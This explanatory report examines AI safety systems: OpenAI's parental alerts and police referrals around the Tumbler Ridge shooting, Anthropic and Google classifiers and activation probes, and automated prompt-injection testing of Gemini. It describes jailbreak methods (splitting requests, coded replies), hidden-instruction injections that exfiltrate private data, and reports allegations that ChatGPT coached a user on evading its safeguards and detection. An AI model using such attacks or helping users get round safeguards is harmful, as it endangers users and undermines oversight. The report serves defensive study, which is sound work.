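The Institute received four alerts in its longer mental health tests, which ran for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

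OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, a process it says takes several hours. It added this requirement to its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft. The Institute found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less, but did not publish how many were in each group. If six had been linked long enough, zero alerts would still be compatible with a system that catches up to 39% of such conversations. That rate would be poor, but the test would not show that the system ignores first disclosures altogether.

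The evidence about account history is weaker still. The new accounts were free, while the account that produced the two later alerts was paid, so the accounts differed in more than their history. Also, two of the four characters the testers played had an eating disorder, and alerts for eating disorders went live only on 10 September.

Still, the Institute's explanation is plausible, because waiting for more evidence reduces the false alerts caused by the low base rate. With the classifier from the earlier example, ten out of eleven alerts based on a single message would be wrong. Waiting for a second flag would raise precision from 9% to 99% if the errors were independent. They are not, since a teenager who writes dark fiction may trigger the classifier every time, but a second flag would still help. A false alert can also do harm. One of the testers' characters lived with an abusive father,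 and an alert might have put a real child in her position in danger.

If the system waits, it may miss a teenager who reveals a crisis for the first time. The Institute compares ChatGPT unfavourably with mental health apps for teenagers, which phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. But those apps have an easier task. If 5% of the messages on such an app showed signs of an emergency, a single flag from the same hypothetical classifier would be correct 98% of the time.

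For the most explicit statements, ChatGPT could alert a parent after one message if a second, stricter model also flags it. Whether this would work depends on how many false alerts it would send, which only OpenAI can measure. OpenAI has released its first report on teen use (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Future editions could include how many alerts parents received and how many concerned a real emergency.

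## The flagged account in the Tumbler Ridge shooting

When testers posed as teenagers in crisis, most of OpenAI's alerts to parents did not arrive. Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, OpenAI's software did flag her account, and staff reviewed it.

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said about 25 people were injured. On 21 February Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

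OpenAI had two chances to alert the police. The first was in June 2025, when its software had to detect the account, reviewers had to understand what they were reading, and the case had to meet the company's threshold for a police referral. After the ban, OpenAI had a second chance if it recognised the shooter when she returned with another account.

### Detection and human review in June 2025

The most detailed official account is a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

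So detection worked at least once, but it is less clear how early it worked. Hopkins (2026), a political commentator, summarises a court filing which alleges that the account holder's messages numbered nearly 29,000 over more than a year. If that is right, she had been using ChatGPT for at least four months before her account was flagged. We don't know when her messages became violent.

Fiction may have made the case harder to judge. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* covers a 90-page complaint that contains a related allegation. Many people write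 violent stories with a chatbot and very few of them hurt anyone, so a reviewer can't tell much from one story.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, describes the intended review process. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer then considers the flagged part alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, and dismisses the case, bans the user or escalates. Investigators assess escalated cases using structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult ones. Some of these steps were added after June 2025, so the people who reviewed Van Rootselaar's account may have had less help.

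### A small team and a long queue

An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, mentions "a small team" that reviews users who plan to harm others. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny group searching through millions of messages. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as though she was reading people's diaries for a living.

At five seconds a message, one person would need about eight months of full-time work to read a million messages. Reading 29,000 messages from a single user would take a full working week. Reviewers therefore must rely on excerpts, and software probably chooses many of them.

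Even a slight shortage of reviewers causes long delays if it lasts. To take invented numbers, if a team can clear 1,000 flags a day and 1,050 arrive, after 60 days the backlog is 3,000 and a new flag waits three days. Reading the most alarming flags first makes sense, but it shifts the delay to cases that software has ranked as mild, which could include a plan disguised as a story.

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds its software uses to detect violence. Lower thresholds would catch more real cases but, as with mental health emergencies, most of the extra flags would be false alarms. Without more reviewers, the added flags could make the company slower to notice an urgent case. OpenAI's April post doesn't say how many reviewers it has or how long a flag usually waits for review, so outsiders can't tell how many more flags the team could handle before urgent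 cases are delayed.

A backlog doesn't seem to explain what happened in June 2025, though. Reviewers did reach the account, and OpenAI banned it within the month.

### Did employees want to call the police?

O'Leary's letter presents the decision as a straightforward application of the rule and mentions no disagreement. According to Hopkins, the court filing alleges that OpenAI's own threat team urged the company to call the police and that the company refused. Davis (2026) makes a similar claim about staff and leadership in *OpenAI Staff Urged Police Referral Months Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, a newsletter from 8 December.

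This evidence is weak so far, because both writers are commentators and the filing comes from people who are suing the company. But the allegation is compatible with O'Leary's account, since reviewers could have thought the police should know while their superiors held that the case fell short of the written threshold. If so, a looser threshold would fix only part of the problem, and OpenAI would also need a rule about who decides when reviewers disagree with their managers. The same problem arose with the GPT-4o update, when the company reportedly overruled a warning from employees.

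### From imminent planning to imminent risk

The old threshold required "credible and imminent planning". In practice, OpenAI seems to have looked for a target, a means and a time. A message such as "I will shoot my manager on Friday with my brother's rifle" would clearly meet the threshold, but weeks of messages describing school shootings might not if they never named a school.

Under the newer criteria, OpenAI refers a case to the police when there is an imminent and credible *risk* of harm to others, even if the user never mentions a target, means or time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

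Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented the looser rule as a new promise. O'Leary's letter describes it as a change OpenAI had already made, with help from experts that began "several months ago". The new criteria were therefore probably at least partly in force before the shooting, while OpenAI still had the banned account in its records. A company that loosens such a rule can recheck the accounts it banned under the old one. This takes much less work than reviewing new flags, and here it might have led to a referral before February. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention such a recheck.

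The new rule still requires an *imminent* risk, which is also odd, because Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. If the June account meets the new standard, either its contents suggested a much earlier attack or OpenAI now interprets "imminent" very broadly. Police and users would benefit from knowing which.

The statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is hard to evaluate, because everyone at the company now knows what the account's owner did. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with several hundred other flagged cases from that summer, remove the names, and give them to reviewers who hadn't read about the shooting. This would show whether reviewers applying the new criteria would refer this account, and how many others they would refer. Catching this account would be unimpressive if they referred half of the cases.

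### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar continued to use ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people it had banned for violence, but the system did not catch her. The company found the second account only after the authorities released her name, and then shared the account with the police.

Such systems generally compare new accounts with banned ones, using details like phone numbers, payment cards and devices. They make so many comparisons that even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If a million people open accounts each day and the company checks them against 10,000 banned users, the software compares ten billion pairs a day. An error rate of one in a billion would produce ten false matches daily, and one in ten million would produce 1,000. Siblings who share a laptop, or pupils who share a school's network, make false matches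 more likely.

O'Leary promised to improve this system and to prioritise "the highest risk offenders". Prioritising them is sensible because a list of 100 dangerous users instead of 10,000 produces a hundredth as many pairs, so the company can accept much weaker evidence of a match and still have few false alarms. But the shorter list helps only if it includes the right people, and OpenAI had judged in June 2025 that this user did not warrant a call to the police.

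Another drawback of a ban without a referral is that the user learns the company has noticed them. If they return unrecognised, reviewers no longer have the history that made the account alarming. Hopkins reports an allegation that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on avoiding detection after the ban. Leaving a dangerous user's account open to watch it would be hard to defend. It is better to keep the history and attach it to any later account, though this also depends on recognising the person.

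Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April post says how often the company catches banned users who return. OpenAI could measure this by having staff open accounts, get them banned, and try to come back with a new email address or phone.

### A referral that led to an arrest

In a Florida case, flagged ChatGPT conversations led to an arrest. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on reporting by the Palm Beach Post, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst whose girlfriend had left him in March 2026. He told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He planned to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and shoot her if she refused to take him back. Software flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest.

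IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that the Florida man pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. Detectives also had screenshots of threatening messages he had sent to his ex-girlfriend. They could therefore check the chat records against other evidence, and his conduct towards her was a crime regardless of what he told ChatGPT.

The Florida man named a victim, a weapon and a place, so he would probably have met OpenAI's old threshold. His case is good evidence that a referral can protect someone, but it is little evidence about the vaguer cases that OpenAI changed the rule to cover.

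Other companies also refer users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is slightly more than two a day, or about one for every six million weekly users. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline.

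It is hard to say whether that is too many or too few. The new criteria have changed OpenAI's practice greatly if it made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, but hardly at all if it made 180. We would also need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and in how many cases the police found a real danger. The police may never tell OpenAI the outcome, in which case the company couldn't calculate what share of its referrals involved a real danger.

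OpenAI plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Rijo expects reports starting early that year. In the October post, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and respond more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. These limits could make an attack harder to plan, but they don't affect whom OpenAI reports.

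### Preventable deaths and wrongly reported users

Those who blame OpenAI argue that the company considered the user dangerous enough to ban, that it had people whose job was to consider a referral, and that a report would have taken almost no effort. Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

We can't be sure that a report to police would have prevented the shooting. Officers would have received it eight months before the attack, it might not have named a target or a date, and they might have had no grounds for an arrest. But they could have visited the family and asked about weapons, which OpenAI could not do.

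The case against a low threshold rests on the people who would never have hurt anyone. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged user will attack, $s$ the chance that a report stops the attack, $V$ the harm of an attack and $W$ the harm of reporting an innocent person. A report does more good than harm when

$$p\,s\,V > (1-p)\,W.$$

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful report and the police would stop half of the attacks, it is worth reporting anyone whose $p$ is above roughly 0.2%. At that threshold, the company would report about 500 harmless people for each real attacker. Someone who thinks an attack is only 100 times as bad should accept about 50, which is a threshold of about 2%. Both thresholds are far below the certainty implied by "credible and imminent planning", so the calculation supports OpenAI's looser rule. But police who receive hundreds of useless reports will take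 the next one less seriously, which will lower $s$.

$W$ can also be large. An armed police visit is frightening and sometimes dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. Unlike a ban, it can't be reversed on appeal.

The formula also leaves out people who stop confiding in the chatbot because they fear a report. Huxiu compares this with the American dispute over the Tarasoff case of the 1970s, which gave therapists a duty to protect people their patients threaten. Patients may then hide the thoughts they need help with. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask further questions before calling anyone. OpenAI has reduced the problem somewhat by not reporting users who threaten only themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how many people the remaining rule deters, so it is difficult to weigh this objection against eight deaths.

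Privacy advocates would add that reviewers must read many innocent people's conversations to find one dangerous user. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages so that even its own staff can't read them, with automated systems passing only critical risks to "a small, highly vetted team". That would protect most users, but reviewers might see less of the context they need to decide fairly. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that people already read users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models, which weakens the company's appeal to privacy.

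Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, according to a later court ruling, so a parent or local crisis service might have been a better first contact than the police. OpenAI introduced parental controls only in the autumn after the ban, and they work only if a family has linked its accounts.

### Canada's demands and the lawsuits

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders in February and threatened to regulate chatbots if companies could not show proper safeguards. O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting. Besides the changes to referrals and repeat offenders, she promised a direct contact for Canadian police and local helplines for users in distress.

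Families of victims filed seven lawsuits in California. School staff and students filed another 30 in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later, on 21 September, the province also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

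OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of its arguments. The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, although neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. OpenAI also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, an American law against disclosing people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Corley ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

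The logs should help show what reviewers could have seen in June 2025 and how much of it looked like fiction. The plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal messages to establish whether employees asked for a call to the police and who refused.

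## Filters that check every message

OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations only after software had flagged her account. To stop its chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, a company has to act before the user reads the answer. That leaves no time for human review, so the company runs a safety classifier on every message. The classifier has to withstand attempts to fool it without adding much to the cost of each answer or blocking many honest questions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published detailed accounts of how they try to do this.

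### From a written list to training data

Anthropic starts with a list of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons. The forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted topics include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without the permitted topics, a classifier might learn to flag any mention of chemistry as dangerous.

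A classifier learns from labelled examples. Anthropic generates these with a language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model writes questions for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software then translates and rewords the examples, or disguises them with known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards. Engineers also add harmless material from outside contractors to reduce false alarms.

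If a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples. But the suspicious questions a model writes may differ from the ones people really type. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), which describes Anthropic's newer system, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

### Checking a reply while it streams

The 2025 design used two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the reply. After each token the model wrote, the second classifier estimated the chance that the complete reply would be harmful, and the software stopped the reply if the estimate crossed a threshold. Checking the reply as it was written let users start reading immediately, but the software couldn't take back what they had already read. In an early test, a bug let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier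 flagged a reply, and one attacker at first appeared to have beaten the whole system.

Engineers can set the threshold using a sample of harmless conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple rule for this. If the classifier wrongly flags a share $\hat{R}$ of $n$ harmless conversations, engineers choose the most sensitive threshold for which

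$$\frac{n\hat{R} + 1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the false alarm rate they are willing to accept. Even if the classifier flags nothing in the sample, the left side is still $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 harmless conversations. The rule keeps the false alarm rate below the target on average, provided that the sample resembles real traffic.

A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a poor classifier, though. Schirmer and colleagues found that a classifier trained to spot harm token by token caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another.

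### Attacks that hide half of the exchange

Anthropic's main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so one answer is of limited use. In an early test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests.

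Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version. It refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues later found two kinds of attack that got through. In the first, the attacker breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble it. In the second, the attacker has the model answer in coded language that looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the question. Both worked because each classifier checked only half of the exchange.

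These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get bad advice. However, the gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that a better attack might reduce the model's accuracy even less.

To fix this, Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. It was larger than the old output classifier, and the new system cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers.

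### A cheap check before an expensive one

Nearly all messages are harmless, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on each of them. In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a better second stage. If the first stage costs a share $c_1$ of the main model's computing, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of traffic, the average overhead is

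$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

Suppose the first stage adds 1% to the computing needed for each message it checks, the second adds 50%, and 2% of traffic reaches the second. The overhead is then $0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.02$, or 2%, compared with 50% if the second stage checked everything. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one only uses some extra computing and the user never notices it. Even if the first stage passed on 10% of traffic, the overhead would be 6%.

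The drawback is that attacks the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%, which is less than the second stage would catch alone.

The first stage of Anthropic's first cascade was a language model that cost about a third as much per message as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. It accounted for roughly 77% of the total cost, so any further large saving had to come from that stage. Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text.

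### Why a probe costs almost nothing

To produce each token, a language model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$z = w \cdot x + b.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that a high score $z$ indicates harmful content. The probe reuses computation the main model has already done, whereas a separate classifier must process the conversation from scratch. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

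Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful reply and a harmless one may open with the same polite sentence. If the training examples contain both, ordinary training pushes the score for that harmless sentence towards 50%. Anthropic therefore gives more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. With its settings, a token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the opening sentence has little effect on training. The training also averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't stop a reply.

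The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so Anthropic's final system combines their scores for doubtful cases, giving the probe 55% of the weight. In tests, a combination of this kind blocked more attacks than either did alone.

### What each version refused and cost

For the newer systems, Anthropic counted serious attacks, meaning those that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

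| Version | Serious attacks found | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the filters now need less computing. The last column compares the filters with each other, not with the main model. If the 2025 design still added about 24% to the main model's computing, the newest system would add a little under 1%, although both the filters and the models they protect have changed since then.

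Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic measured these rates at different times, so small differences may reflect changes in what people asked.

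The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Together, the three newer systems had eight serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, which makes luck a less likely explanation for their lower rate. The attackers in the last two tests had sample questions and larger rewards, so the figures may understate the progress.

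No one in the final test, which took about 1,700 hours, found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But at one serious attack per 198,000 attempts, 1,000 people who each tried 200 times would find about one, and whoever found it could share it for everyone else to use until Anthropic noticed.

### One million wrongful refusals a day

At one billion messages a day, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.1% means one million wrongful refusals a day. Halving the rate to 0.05% would still leave 500,000.

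Most refusals are probably mistakes, because real attempts to build weapons are rare. This is the same base-rate problem as with mental health emergencies. A company can accept a high share of mistakes more easily in refusals than in reports to the police, since a student who can't get an answer about enzymes can rephrase the question or open a textbook.

Wrongful refusals don't affect all users equally, though. If the filter wrongly refuses 0.1% of all messages, and all of those refusals fall on the 1% of messages about chemistry or biology, it wrongly refuses one in ten of the messages on those subjects. A biologist could find the chatbot nearly useless even though the overall rate is low. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A company should therefore measure refusals by subject as well as overall.

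### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with hacking. These are particularly hard to detect because a request to find a weakness in a program may come from an attacker or from the person responsible for fixing it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested several probe designs on only users' prompts, not the replies. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary language model, as a classifier.

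| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Sliding-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

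The first two probes did reasonably well on short attacks but almost completely failed when the same kind of request was buried in a huge amount of code. The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.2, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones.

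Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one in a million chance of scoring high enough to trigger a false alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. One of Google's probes that used the highest score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

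Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a short harmful passage stands out but a single strange token usually doesn't. It flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

Google's researchers also tested a cascade that sent only uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, and the researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company with other priorities might choose differently. These results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The false alarm rates come from test sets and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's refusals on real traffic.

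### Why a new model can break a probe

A probe's weights are only meaningful for the model it was trained on. If a new model has a different number of activations, the old probe won't run. An update that keeps the model the same size but changes what its activations represent is more dangerous, because the probe still produces scores, but they may no longer track harm. A separate classifier that reads text is less exposed to this problem, because the meaning of a sentence doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

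Changes to the serving software can cause the same kind of silent failure. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source tool from his company, Wrynx, for running probes on live traffic. He warns that in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the obvious place to read some models' activations contains only part of the numbers a probe needs. An engineer who read from there would see no error message. To catch such faults, engineers can add attacks and harmless prompts to their regression suite and check that the probe still separates them.

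They also have to decide what happens if a probe takes too long. Khatri's tool can either let the reply continue unchecked or stop it. Letting it continue is sensible for a probe that monitors quality, but attackers could bypass a weapons filter set up this way if they found a prompt that slowed the probe down.

### How far the developers trust their filters

Neither company claims to have solved the problem. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. None of the paid attackers found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage cascade, but experts outside that programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

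Anthropic has since automated more of its own attacks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out to build a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It compared the system with the attacks people had found on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. This should help Anthropic find weaknesses sooner, though well-funded attackers can presumably automate their searches too.

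On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to help safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them.

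The pause delays products that Anthropic could sell, so it is stronger evidence of the company's doubts about its safeguards than a cautious sentence in a paper. The filters haven't necessarily got worse. A filter that misses 1% of attacks may be good enough for a model that gives mediocre advice on weapons but not for one that gives expert advice, because each miss then does more harm.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, worries that monitors reading only a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Because of this trend, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve and deploy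 monitors that read a model's internal activity, as probes do. He is mainly concerned with catching misbehaviour by the model itself, so his warning is not a judgement on the filters against weapons.

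## Automated attack testing for assistants that read web pages and email

The filters on Claude and Gemini mostly guard against users who ask for something harmful. An assistant that reads web pages and email must also withstand attacks from other people, because anyone whose text it reads can try to give it instructions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use software to search for such attacks, then train their models to resist the ones that work.

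### How prompt injection works

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a pancake recipe on a website. The site's owner has added an instruction for AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of syrup, written in white on a white background. The reader can't see it, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the page. If the assistant recommends the syrup in its summary, the owner has carried out a prompt injection, in which an assistant treats instructions hidden in a web page, email or file as if they came from its user.

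Text on a web page can act as an instruction to an assistant because the language model receives the user's request and the page as one sequence of text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that current models do not perfectly separate instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. A web form can reject a phone number that contains letters, but no such rule can identify an instruction in ordinary prose.

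Hidden instructions are much more dangerous when the assistant can send mail, buy things or open files than when they can only make it show a syrup advertisement. For example, an attacker who knows only the user's email address could, without their password, send an email with a hidden line that makes the assistant forward the user's tax documents.

### Google's attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind has run automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Its researchers found the first successful prompt injections by hand, but new versions came out too quickly to keep testing that way.

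Each test imitates a product in which Gemini can use email or a calendar. The researchers generate a fictional conversation that contains a private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that contains a candidate attack inserted by software. The attack succeeds if Gemini issues a command that would send the private detail to the attacker. A program can check this exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

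The researchers search for better attacks in three ways. In the first, one model proposes an attack and a second suggests improvements based on how close Gemini came to obeying. The second, a tree search, writes several variants of an attack, drops the least promising and writes new variants of the rest. The third adds random characters to a plain request and keeps any that make success more likely. The researchers then test the best attacks on conversations not used in the search. Finding a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

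To train Gemini 2.5 to resist injected instructions, Google's team turned successful attacks into thousands of variants and paired each with a response showing the model ignoring the injection and doing what the user had asked. The training data included attacks that misused email but none that misused the calendar, so the calendar results show how well the resistance carries over to a new tool.

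| Where the attack was hidden | Search method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Proposals and criticism | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Random characters | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Proposals and criticism | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Random characters | 98.6% | 0% |

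The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. But a real attacker would use whichever method works best, and the best one for calendar invitations still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

A safeguard outside the weights helped far more in this case. When the researchers followed the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information, the tree search succeeded against Gemini only 6.2% of the time. With the same warning, it had succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for instance when booking a flight.

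Google runs its attacks against past, current and new versions, as in regression testing. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model family's technical report, describes a broader programme that also looks for unhelpful answers and policy violations, and quickly turns its findings into new test and training sets. These figures are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how well Google's current models resist injection.

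### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters the defence

Google also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks that its software had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. The old attacks exploited weaknesses that training had partly removed, while searching for new attacks could reveal those that remained.

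The score on a fixed set of attacks is also an average. If 99 attacks out of 100 always fail and one always works, the model scores 99%, but an attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works and can use it on everybody. Repeated attempts are also likely to succeed eventually, even when no single attack is reliable. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 250 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

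*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that only change the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search, which adjusts its attacks to the defence, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

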